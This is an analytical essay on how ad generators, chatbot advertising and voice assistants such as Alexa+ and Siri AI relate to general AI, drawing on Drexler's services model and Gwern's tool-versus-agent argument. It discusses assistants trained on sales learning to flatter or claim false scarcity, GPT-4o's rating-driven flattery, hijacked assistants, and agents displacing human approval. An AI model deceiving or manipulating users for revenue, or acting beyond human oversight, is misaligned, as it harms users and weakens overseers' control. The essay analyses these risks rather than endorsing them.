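Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to let businesses enter a card number and a goal and leave the rest to AI. Meta reportedly thought this could happen by the end of 2026, but the marketers whom Marketing Brew interviewed in April thought it was much further off. Many of their clients were wary of the legal risks of AI-generated images. Some complained that Meta kept switching on AI features without telling them, although since March Meta has saved the preferences of advertisers who opt out of its AI creative tools.

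In June Meta announced new features for creating ads, testing them and generating text (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). By October it also had a studio where marketers can generate versions of a video ad with different lengths, captions or endings, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). Zuckerberg told investors that nine million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI creative tools, and that the company was rolling out "end-to-end" tools to help advertisers use performance data to make creative decisions. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* also reported that Meta credited its ad models and its AI-driven understanding of users with contributing to an 8.3% rise in Facebook ad clicks and a 15.7% rise in conversions (purchases or other actions an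 advertiser wants). Since the reported rise in conversions was larger than the rise in clicks, at least some of the extra clicks probably led to conversions.

Google has gone about as far with search ads. Advertisers traditionally chose the keywords that triggered an ad and wrote the ad themselves. Google says its AI Max product finds relevant searches beyond those keywords, generates ad copy from the advertiser's website to match what the person is looking for, and can choose which page of the site to send them to. In May, Marketing Brew's *Google announces new AI Mode ad formats and agentic commerce tools* reported that a related testing tool helps advertisers identify which material performs best.

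Adoption of AI Max is partly Google's decision. *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (AdExchanger, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of advertisers had taken it up by April 2026, and Google said that from September it would automatically move several older types of campaign to AI Max. Advertisers have some control. They can describe what they want in ordinary language, and *Google Ads Text Customization Asset Previews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that since October they have been able to preview the text that Google's AI generates. But previewing samples is a weaker check than picking every text that runs, as advertisers do in AdLlama's tool.

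### Ads inside chat assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. About 60,000 advertisers were active in early October, by an estimate quoted in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

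The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. In an example from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone asking about recipes might see an ad for meal kits. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", using the current conversation, the text of the ad and hints from the advertiser about suitable topics. If the user allows personalization, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's saved memories of that user. When several ads qualify, the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first. Advertisers don't see the conversations, and OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

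The advertisers' edition of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says advertisers can ask the system to aim for views, clicks or conversions. It recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reported that most campaigns now bid on clicks or outcomes, though it is unclear how often those clicks lead to purchases.

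So part of ChatGPT has a score that depends on what users do. OpenAI says that it is separate from the model that writes the answers, that ads never influence the answers, and that the company doesn't optimize for time spent. If so, the ad system can choose which ad a person sees next to a conversation but can't steer the conversation toward a sale. The separation is a company policy that OpenAI could change. The ads have already become harder to tell apart from the rest of the page. AdExchanger described a change from a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label to a format with no box and a label off to one side. OpenAI maintains that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad.

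Google's AI Mode answers searches in conversation. *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of ads that Gemini, Google's general model, writes for each search. If someone asks how to make their home smell like a spa, Gemini writes an ad for a suitable product and highlights the features relevant to the question. A second format places ads within AI Mode's lists of recommendations. Both formats carry a "Sponsored" label and an explanation of the product, which Gemini also writes and Google describes as independent. An advertiser can set rules for such ads in advance but can hardly approve each one, since the text doesn't exist until somebody searches.

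In October Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). It also began testing ads for people who have connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode, a group it had previously excluded. According to the help page quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, the ads won't draw directly on anyone's inbox but may use summaries and inferences that Google makes from it. An ad could then reflect much more about a person than their latest question. Google's separate Gemini app had no ads as of spring 2026, when an executive said they might come later (Android Central, 2026, *Google flips the script, reportedly considers putting ads in Gemini app*).

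Both companies are also working on ads that can hold a conversation. In Google's version, a student comparing universities can click on an ad and question an AI agent, which answers from the university's website and may bring the university a likely applicant. OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September. An agent like this can respond to a person's doubts one at a time, and the result the advertiser cares about comes only at the end. If a company trained the agent on that result, training would reward each message for bringing the person closer to it, so the horizon would be a whole conversation instead of AdLlama's single text. Jiang and colleagues suggest extending their method in this direction, for example by training a customer support agent on measures such as satisfaction scores.

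## Voice assistants: from fixed commands to acting for the user

People have been talking to voice assistants since Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011. For most of that time, an assistant could do only what programmers had prepared, usually one request at a time. Amazon and Apple have now rebuilt theirs around general models, so of the three products, the voice assistant comes closest to a narrow system turning into a general one.

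### "Wake me at seven"

In the older design, a small model on the speaker checked the incoming sound many times a second for a wake word, such as "Alexa". Like a spam filter, it compared a probability, here that the word had been spoken, with a threshold. If the threshold was too low, the television could activate the speaker, and if it was too high, people had to repeat themselves. Once the model detected the word, the speaker typically began sending audio to the company's servers.

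There, a speech recognizer turned the sound into text. A common method was to combine how well the sound fits a string of words with how often people say those words:

score = probability of the sound given the words × probability of the words

Suppose the sound fits "wake me at Devon" twice as well as "wake me at seven", but people say the sentence with "seven" 10,000 times as often. "Seven" is then 5,000 times as likely to be what the speaker said.

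Next, a classifier assigned the text to one of a fixed list of request types. It might give "set an alarm" a probability of 95% and "set a reminder" 3%. Another model picked out the details needed for an alarm, in this case labeling "seven" as the time. The rest was ordinary code written by a programmer: a rule for choosing between morning and evening, a function that added 7:00 to the list of alarms, and a reply with a blank for the time. A speech synthesizer then read the completed reply aloud.

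Machine learning made fixed-command assistants better at recognizing words and sorting requests. It played little part in deciding what to do, because programmers had already written the action for each type of request. If a user slept through an alarm, the assistant wouldn't try a louder one the next day unless a programmer had written that behavior.

### Why thousands of skills did not add up

Amazon calls Alexa's add-on abilities "skills", and outside developers wrote thousands of them. For each skill, the developer supplied the request types, some sample phrases, the details to extract and the code to run. A taxi skill might have the request types "book a ride", "cancel my ride" and "where is my driver", with a slot for the pickup address. Building it did not make Alexa better at other tasks, such as setting alarms. The skills shared some parts, such as the speech recognizer and the software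 for recognizing times and place names, so improvements there helped all of them, but only by making Alexa better at turning speech into the right words and labels.

Adding skills also made requests harder to sort. "Play *Frozen*" is easy to sort for an assistant that only plays music, but the same request fits three categories once the assistant can also play films and audiobooks.

The larger problem was combining skills. "Wake me at seven unless my first meeting is canceled" requires both the alarm and the calendar. A classifier that has to pick one category would probably pick the alarm and drop the condition. Programmers could write special code for this pair, but 1,000 skills make 499,500 pairs, and some requests need three skills. A person who can use an alarm clock and read a calendar can combine the two without being taught how.

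Siri came out of CALO, the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", a five-year project that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding in 2003. SRI International, a research institute in California, tried to combine many kinds of AI in one assistant that would learn from its users. CALO never approached general ability, and the products that came out of it, including a smart calendar, a news aggregator and Siri, were much narrower than its broad aims. CALO's chief architect, Adam Cheyer, co-founded the company behind Siri in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010.

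Alexa arrived in 2014 and gained skills for a decade. A Japanese account of an Amazon press event, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), quotes a manager as saying that customers in Japan had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years. The manager's examples were alarms, weather, music, films, family calls, lights and air conditioning. Heavy use did not make Alexa general, because after the first thousand requests to turn on a light, further ones contain almost nothing new. Once large language models took off, Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant all fell behind, according to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*.

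### Rebuilding around a language model

In the new design, a language model replaces the classifier and much of the hand-written code. The surrounding software gives the model the user's words, the conversation so far, any saved notes about the user, and a list of tools that describes what each one does and what information it needs. The model then either replies to the user or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

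For the alarm that depends on a meeting, the model might call the calendar tool, find that the meeting is still on, set the alarm for 7:00 and schedule another calendar check for 6:55. Nobody has to write code for this combination, and the alarm tool's code can stay the same. This supports step 1 of the argument, because handling ordinary requests well takes a broad grasp of language.

Voice assistants usually remember things by saving notes. If a user mentions being vegetarian, the software can store that and insert it into later conversations. The model doesn't change, so an assistant can collect a lot of information about a household without becoming more capable.

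In a demonstration at the Japanese event, a presenter asked Alexa+ (the rebuilt Alexa) about sights in Shizuoka, checked which weekends in July were free, and asked what to take up a mountain. Alexa+ listed rainwear among other things. The presenter asked for recommendations, had Alexa+ add the second item to a shopping cart, and moved on to a restaurant booking for four. The older Alexa could have handled most of these requests separately, if the presenter had known which skills to ask for.

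Errors add up over several steps. If a task takes five steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to work about 98% of the time. According to Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals*, Jassy said in 2025 that most multi-step agents were 30% to 60% accurate and that Amazon was aiming for 90% with its own web-browsing agent. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures are better read as Alexa+'s starting point.

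### Alexa+ and Siri AI in late 2026

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. It can order takeout, book restaurants and rides, and schedule home repairs. It uses language models from Amazon's own Nova family and from Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026) reported that Amazon opened it to all US Prime members in February 2026 at no extra charge.

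A month later, an Amazon director told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* that tens of millions of members were using Alexa+. It can spread quickly because people already have the hardware at home, and 97% of Amazon's devices are compatible (Storyboard18, *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption*). In October, Amazon announced tablets built around Alexa+ (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*). It also began early access in Japan (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

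Some users did not want the change. A reviewer for Fortune (2025) asked Alexa+ to adjust a setting, but it moved the setting in the opposite direction, and fixing it took several minutes. When the reviewer questioned its advice about a Spotify problem, Alexa+ replied, in effect, "it's your problem, not mine". After Amazon began upgrading some Prime members automatically, enough of them objected that the company let people switch back to the old Alexa with a voice command, according to Newsbeast's *Amazon Alexa+*.

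Apple took longer. In 2024 it demonstrated a Siri that could answer "when does my mom's flight land?" by combining personal information. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported that by March 2025 Apple had shipped custom emoji, writing help and a link to ChatGPT, but had delayed the features that had excited people most. Apple employees told reporters that the company had split Siri in two, with old code for requests such as alarms and new code for requests that drew on personal data. Individual features might work well, but problems appeared when engineers combined them.

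In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). In tests the next month, Siri was still sometimes slow to respond, and it processed some requests incorrectly or passed them to ChatGPT unnecessarily, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in BGR's *Some Advanced Siri Features May Be Delayed Until iOS 27*. In May, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the delay.

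Apple (2026) announced the result, Siri AI, in June. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and act across apps. By then, Apple's rivals had moved on to agents that write code and handle workplace tasks (Axios, *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*, 2026).

Apple released Siri AI as a beta on September 14, with a waitlist for access. By November, Apple was using the waitlist only when demand was high, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026). Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices, according to TheWrap's *Apple Services Hit All-Time High of Over $31 Billion*, but the new Siri works on far fewer. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, for example, and at launch it was unavailable in China and on iPhones in the European Union.

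Early users lost the thread of a conversation when the connection dropped, and responses were slow on the Apple Watch. РБК-Україна's *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, relaying Macworld, also listed a lack of long-term memory. Users can reopen old conversations in the Siri app, so the complaint seems to be that Siri doesn't use them to learn about the user. For now, Alexa+ has more long-term memory, while Siri can search more of what people keep on their phones.

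### In what sense the products grew

Alexa became able to handle almost any request when language models that learned from broad data replaced its older technology, not because its alarm or taxi skill gradually became more general. Someone who has owned an Echo speaker since 2016 could still reasonably think that Alexa has grown, because the speaker, the name and the account are the same and it can now do far more.

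Apple's account is the best evidence on this point, because Apple tried both approaches. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, told reporters that his team had first extended the original Siri so that it could call tools, and "had it working". 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* reports that the team decided this version fell short of their vision and rebuilt Siri from the ground up on Apple's new models. Rockwell was explaining an embarrassing delay, so his account may make the events sound tidier than they were. Apple chose to replace the old Siri even though it had strong reasons to reuse it, but this doesn't show that extending it was impossible.

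The old Siri's users don't seem to have contributed much to the new models either. Apple said in its description of those models that it doesn't train them on users' private data or on their interactions with its products. If so, the models behind Siri AI learned nothing directly from fifteen years of requests to Siri, though Apple's designers presumably learned what people ask for. The finished model does use personal data, for example when it looks up a hotel confirmation in someone's email.

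Some old parts survive inside the new systems. In 2025, Android users could replace Google Assistant with Gemini, but Gemini, a general model, still used the narrower Google Assistant as a tool for some tasks.

So step 2 describes the product fairly well but the software badly. Commercial pressure did turn a narrow product into a much more general one, and the companies spent heavily on it, but the change came suddenly, when they replaced the old software. Someone watching the old Alexa for signs of growing intelligence would have seen very little until Amazon switched their household to a different system.

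### Why an assistant has more scope to influence people

A spam filter can hide a message and an ad gets a moment of attention, but a voice assistant can find out why someone is hesitating, respond to that reason, and return to the subject the next week. When it answers aloud, it usually offers only one or two options because listening to ten is tedious. The listener may never learn what the others were.

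Assistants also reach settings that ads usually don't. Panos Panay, who runs Alexa, told Fortune (2025) that the point of Alexa+ is to listen in and help with a debate, such as where to eat, without anyone picking up a phone. It can then book the table through one of more than 150 partner companies. At the Japanese event, another Amazon manager suggested that children could use Alexa+ for help with homework, and that older people could use it to check their medication and book medical appointments. Many of these people will have trouble checking what an assistant tells them. Those who have relied on Alexa for years may also trust the new version because the old one always set their alarms correctly, although the two versions have very little in common.

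When a voice assistant can buy things, customers lose a step at which they might change their minds. The Amazon director who spoke to Modern Retail had used Alexa+ to think of a birthday present for a son. They settled on an electric guitar, and the director told Alexa+ to buy one automatically if the price fell below a set amount. The same system helped choose the present, stored the choice and could buy it later. This wasn't manipulative, since the director chose the guitar and set the price. But with an ad, someone else's software suggests the guitar, and the customer still has to go and buy it.

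An assistant can affect people other than its user. Siri AI can draft a message in the tone and punctuation its user normally uses with the recipient. ELOPe, the email program in *Avogadro Corp*, also tailored messages to each recipient, but to persuade them. Apple describes the feature only as imitating the user's style, though a message that sounds just like a friend is probably more persuasive.

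Apple has warned about the power of assistants while disputing EU rules that require it to open its phones to rival ones. Apple objected, in a statement quoted in MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026), that other companies' AI could then read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's ongoing control. It added that security researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple has an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, but hijacking is a real problem, and an outsider who hijacks an assistant also gains the trust its user places in it.

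An assistant could influence people in these ways, but the published figures are weak evidence of whether any assistant does. Amazon says that customers complete three times as many purchases through Alexa+ as through the old Alexa. This could reflect persuasion, but Alexa+ can also handle orders that the old version would have got wrong, and keen shoppers may have been the first to try it. Users of Alexa for Shopping, a separate chatbot formerly called Rufus, spend 50% more than other customers, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026), but people who consult a shopping chatbot have often already decided to buy something.

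### What an assistant's training could reward

Whether an assistant has an incentive to use this influence depends on what the company rewards during training. The company could reward it for completing tasks, getting high user ratings, keeping people using it, or increasing how much they buy.

Of these, task completion depends least on the user's state of mind, because software can check it, for example by looking for the alarm in the list of alarms. But an assistant can influence which task the user chooses. If it is scored on the share of requests it completes, it can raise its score by persuading someone who wants a fully booked restaurant to accept one with a free table. That may help the user, or it may lead them to miss the dinner they wanted.

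Ratings depend on what the user thinks of an answer, and people can judge its tone at once but often can't judge its accuracy. Flattery can therefore earn good ratings, as OpenAI found in 2025 after using ratings to train an update to GPT-4o. Continued use is measured over a much longer period, and an assistant could increase it by being useful for months, but also by making people feel unable to manage without it.

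Sales are the easiest to quantify. Suppose customers ask an assistant for a rain jacket, and 50% buy if it suggests a $60 jacket, while 30% buy if it suggests a $130 one. The cheaper jacket does better if the assistant is scored on purchases, but the expensive one does better if it is scored on revenue, averaging $39 per request instead of $30. If the assistant adds that only two are left, and this raises the share who buy the expensive jacket to 40%, revenue per request rises to $52. Training on revenue would therefore reward the claim, true or false, unless the score also penalized lying.

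Apple has disclosed more about its training than Amazon has in its announcements. It used supervised fine-tuning followed by several stages of reinforcement learning, but its description omits what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Apple's own staff graded the finished models' answers on truthfulness, presentation and whether they followed instructions. In side-by-side comparisons, they preferred the main new server model on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. If Apple also trained on judgments like these, the models could have learned to please the graders. But as long as Apple keeps users' interactions out of training, Siri AI can't raise its training score by changing its users, for the same reason that AdLlama couldn't raise its score by changing readers.

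Apple also has less reason than an ad-funded company to prolong conversations, since every request that runs on a server costs it money. In November, it began testing daily limits on free use of Siri AI, with paid upgrades. The upgrades weaken this point somewhat, because Apple could earn money from heavy users.

Amazon's announcements focus on business results. The director told Modern Retail that customers talk to Alexa twice as much as before and that their use keeps growing every week, whereas use of a new product normally levels off. Amazon can track conversations and purchases without training on either, so these figures don't show what Alexa+ is rewarded for in training. Anthropic also did part of that training, and it built its models for many customers besides Amazon.

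As with ad generators, a business metric such as sales can shape an assistant without being used in training. For example, Amazon could test several versions and keep the one that sells the most, which might be the pushiest.

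## Four routes from a narrow product to a general system

A narrow product could lead to a general system in at least four ways. Its task might require general ability, so that its makers can keep improving it only by building a general intelligence. Researchers might use a method invented for the product to build something broader. The company might replace the product's core with a general model. Or it might connect many narrow services, or give a tool more freedom to act, until the resulting system can handle most tasks.

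Only the first case has the product itself growing as steps 1 and 2 describe. This difference also matters for the later steps, because an ad generator that grew into a general system would have been scored on clicks all along, while a general model from elsewhere starts out being scored on something else.

### Tasks that demand general ability

Some computer scientists call a task "AI-complete" if a machine would need general intelligence to do it perfectly. The name comes from complexity theory, in which a fast method for any "NP-complete" problem would yield a fast method for every problem in a large class. The comparison is loose because nobody has proved that any task is AI-complete, whereas mathematicians have proved that some problems are NP-complete. Some people once thought, wrongly, that chess would require general intelligence.

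Translation is a common example. To translate "The parcel didn't fit in the box because it was too big" into French, a translator has to decide whether "it" is the parcel (*il*) or the box (*elle*). Here it is the parcel, but if "big" becomes "small", it is the box. The translator has to know how containers work, because the grammar allows either reading. Other sentences require some knowledge of law or chemistry. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise expects that deep knowledge of fields from psychology to engineering could improve translation.

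Predicting text rewards even broader knowledge. A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and training penalizes it according to the probability it gave to the real one:

penalty in bits = −log₂(probability of what actually came next)

If the model gave a probability of 1/2 to what actually comes next, the penalty is 1 bit, and if it gave 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits. Knowing about heat helps to predict what follows "She left the ice cream in the sun and it", and being able to multiply helps to predict what follows "17 × 3 =". Text covers most of what people know and do, so a model trained on enough of it can almost always lower the penalty by learning something more.

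In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI tried this with text from a single shop. They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network summarized the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units, which it updated at every character. After a month of training on four graphics cards, its average penalty was 1.12 bits per character, which corresponds to giving the right character a probability of about 46%.

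The network's training data did not label which reviews were favorable. The researchers then tested whether its units could help classify film reviews, and found that one unit tracked how positive the text was. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of reviews from the film site IMDb correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%. The network generated favorable reviews when the researchers held this unit at its positive setting, and mostly complaints when they held it at its negative setting.

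Radford and colleagues aren't sure why this ability ended up in a single unit. They suggest, plausibly, that the network learned to track sentiment because sentiment is such an important part of a review that tracking it helps to predict the text. Someone who has just called a hammock a waste of money is unlikely to recommend it in the next sentence. A network trained on a shop's data, to do something that sounds trivial, acquired an ability that its makers had not specified. On one standard test of film-review sentences, the network beat a combination of 30 models that other researchers had built for the purpose.

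The ability did not extend very far. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the network got 95.22% right, slightly less than the 95.64% of a simple classifier that used common words and short phrases. About ten labeled examples brought the network close to its final accuracy, and using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues point out that people reviewing businesses care about things like location and atmosphere, which hardly come up in product reviews. The network did worse still at judging how closely related two image captions were, such as captions about a sea turtle hunting for fish. The researchers recommended training on a wider mix of text. A larger network might have learned more from the product reviews, but it couldn't have learned much about subjects missing from them.

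Most products are also trained on a narrower task than predicting text, which limits how much ability their training can reward. Suppose a spam filter makes 100 errors per 100,000 messages. In 60 of these, the filter is right but the label is wrong because someone reported a newsletter they had signed up for. A simple check of the sender's domain would fix 30 of the others. Only the remaining 10 require a better understanding of what people write. Even a filter that understood human affairs perfectly would remove at most 10 more errors than the domain check, and it would cost far more. Its developers might still pay for that if the 10 messages were expensive frauds, but each improvement leaves less to gain from the next.

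Drexler goes further, arguing that optimizing a system for a bounded task narrows it. If developers reward a translation system for both quality and efficiency, they push it to use its knowledge of chemistry only for translating. Heavily optimized components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". His argument seems right for a product whose developers try to minimize computation. It is less convincing for large language models, whose developers accepted enormous costs to make them broad and ended up with models that can do many things nobody specifically trained them to do.

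Tasks with few past examples are the most likely to demand general ability. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), a discussion of Drexler's report, gives the example of planning a defense against a nuclear attack. People would have to rely on common sense, which they presumably get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. But with few examples, there is also little data to train a narrow system, so a company that needs such broad knowledge will probably look for a model that already has it.

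### A method that spreads beyond its product

In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer as a better way to translate text. Nearly all of today's large language models are built on this type of neural network. Like the review network, many earlier translation networks processed text in order and carried a running summary forward. A transformer instead lets each word draw directly on every other word in the sentence, using a mechanism called attention.

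For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what the word needs from the rest of the sentence, the key represents what the word can be matched on, and the value is the information it passes on. The network compares the query of word *i* with the key of every word *j*:

weight of word j for word i ∝ e^(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the product qᵢ · kⱼ is larger when the two match well. The network scales the weights to add up to 1, then updates word *i* using the weighted average of all the values. In the sentence about the parcel, suppose the exponent is 3 for "it" and "parcel" and 1.5 for "it" and "box". Ignoring the other words, "parcel" gets a weight of about 82% and "box" about 18%, so the updated numbers for "it" mostly reflect the parcel.

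This procedure is not specific to translation. A transformer can also process all the words of a training text in parallel, which suits chips that do many calculations at once and made it practical to train on far more text. In 2018, OpenAI trained the first GPT model, a transformer that predicted the next piece of text in a collection of books. Its successors used more data and much larger networks.

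| | Translation system, 2017 | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer, usually only the half that generates text |
| Data | Tens of millions of matching sentence pairs | Books, web pages and code on almost every subject |
| Training task | Produce the translation | Predict the next piece of text |
| Scale | About 200 million parameters | 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 (2020) |

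OpenAI reused the architecture from Google's translation research, but it did not start from the parameters that Google's system had learned about English and German, and it never trained the GPT models with translation quality as the goal. Google's translation service remained a translation service, even though the research behind it had just produced the most important component of later general models.

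Products can contribute other parts too. Radford and colleagues ran their experiment on graphics cards, which companies had developed largely for video games. Narrow commercial work can therefore bring AGI sooner without any product becoming more general. But developers can reuse a method without the score that the product was built to maximize, so this route offers little support for the idea that a product built to get clicks would grow into a general intelligence with the same aim. It also depends on someone being willing to pay for the data and training a broad system needs.

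### A general model takes over the core

Once a general model exists, a company can put it inside a narrow product. Meta built AdLlama from a general chat model, and Amazon and Apple rebuilt their voice assistants around general models.

The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written in 2023, explains the commercial logic with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a separate system for each task. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For *n* tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are:

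separate systems: 1,000 × n

one general model: 999 + n

Separate systems and the general model cost the same for a single task. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion, while the general model costs $1.009 trillion. A company with several products would therefore choose the general model even if it had no interest in general intelligence itself. According to the post, many tasks should also be automated at about the same time under these conditions, because each task after the first adds little cost. How sudden this is in practice depends on how gradually general models improve.

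This is the fastest route for a product, but it doesn't always make the product general. AdLlama can only suggest wordings for ads, whatever else its base model could do. According to the post, companies will adapt a general model to a task and then compress it as far as they can, because general models cost more to run. A model that translates probably doesn't need all the breadth of a general model, though one that does a chief executive's job might.

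If a general model replaces the narrow product, there may be less warning when training goes wrong, because the model can already write persuasively when an ad company begins to fine-tune it for clicks. A click-trained system that grew gradually would start out clumsy and get better at influencing people, so its makers might notice the early attempts. The post raises a related concern, that a problem in one base model could carry over to products throughout the economy. It also notes that a few central developers are easier to control than thousands of separate ones.

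### What running costs favor

Sharing a model saves on training, but a large general model is expensive to run on simple requests. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that AI agents make many repetitive requests that need an answer in a fixed format, which a small model can learn to give. It estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. According to *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new chip, Belcak and colleagues also estimated that small models could handle 40–70% of the large-model requests in three open agent systems.

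Belcak and colleagues propose a way to make the switch. The company records what it asks its large model to do, then uses the records to fine-tune small models for the most common jobs. This is close to the reverse of step 2, since the work of a general system becomes training data for narrower ones.

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tried something similar in a home-automation system that people use, although they did not fine-tune the small models they swapped in. The system uses language models to sort the user's message, choose a type of action, operate devices, plan automations, and write code for them. On the first four tasks, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the best local model from two commercial models. In writing code, the local model got 80% of cases right and the commercial ones 94% and 100%.

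They then ran the whole system, with a person judging the results. Using the stronger commercial model only for planning and code worked in 39 of 43 cases, the same as using it for everything, and cut its fees from $2.47 to $0.70. Most of the savings came from having local models operate the devices, because each of those requests includes a list of every device in the building, about 28,000 tokens on average. Running everything locally worked in 35 cases. The fees don't include the cost of the computer that ran the local models, so the true savings are smaller.

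Small models can also fail in ways that an average score hides. When asked to control devices that the building didn't have, one model tried to operate something 87% of the time. Another did nothing in response to every device request, possible or not, so it never switched on the wrong thing.

Other measurements from 2026 suggest that the savings vary a lot:

- In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a small model that wrote clinical notes needed more rounds of correction than a frontier model. It took a median of 172 seconds per note, compared with 61 seconds, so a cost per request would have been misleading.
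- *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) makes the case for a small medical model that costs 0.72 cents per patient case, while two large general models cost 1.10 and 1.28 cents. Over 10,000 cases a year the small model saves $38 to $56, which would hardly pay for an hour of an engineer's time.
- *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) compares models on a set of mathematics problems. The cheapest answered 14.5% correctly at about $60 per million questions. The most accurate answered 81.8% correctly, but cost about 23 times as much.

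I expect companies to choose small models for easy, high-volume tasks such as spam filtering, and large ones where mistakes have serious consequences or requests vary a lot.

Cheaper models aren't necessarily narrow, either. The local models that Kasnesis and colleagues tested were small general models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Some of the small models that Belcak and colleagues recommend were trained on the outputs of a much larger one. So the two pressures are compatible. A company can train one expensive general model, derive cheaper ones from it, and tune some of those for particular jobs, so even a highly specialized product may come from a general model.

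### Joining services and letting tools act

A company might also reach general ability by connecting systems it already has. Drexler thinks this is the most natural path. In his comprehensive AI services model, "general intelligence" describes a collection of systems, none of which needs to be general. One service might translate, another design engines, and others plan or check the work. The collection also includes services that develop new services, so it can expand to tasks nobody had prepared for.

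Drexler compares services to tiles covering a floor, where each point on the floor is a task. Software could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, and pass each task to a nearby service. If a task falls into a gap, a development service trains a system to fill it. He expects specialized services to do well for the same reason companies employ specialists. Organic chemistry has little to do with financial management, so there isn't much benefit in making one system learn both.

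The old Alexa resembled part of this design, but it wasn't a fair test of the full proposal because it couldn't combine its skills well and had no service that could build new ones. Still, Amazon's remedy was to use a general model to coordinate them, which suggests that combining narrow services well may itself require general ability.

*Comments on CAIS* makes a related objection. If people have to specify what each module does and how the modules communicate, the resulting system will lose out to systems that learn their own internal structure, because people don't understand the best structures well enough to design them. Language models have largely borne this out, since nobody divided GPT-4 into, for example, a grammar module and a history module. Drexler accepts that developers may train a single service from end to end, and even that a service may have very broad knowledge. But he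 doubts that putting every ability into a single autonomous agent would add anything valuable.

One idea for keeping people safe is to build only "tool AIs", which leave the acting to humans. Google Maps, for example, suggests routes but doesn't drive. The pseudonymous writer Gwern responds to this idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expects agents, which act on their own, to outcompete tool AIs because they have advantages in both economics and intelligence.

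The economic advantage comes from removing the human. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. The person may eventually also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, human partners at first improved play, but by around 2007 human mistakes were increasingly causing losses. Gwern mentions that YouTube's recommender went from predicting the next video to using reinforcement learning, which made it more like an agent.

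The advantage in intelligence comes from letting a system choose what to learn from. A program that can request the most informative examples, run experiments or decide which problems need more computation will learn faster than one that is given a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should be at least as good as a tool.

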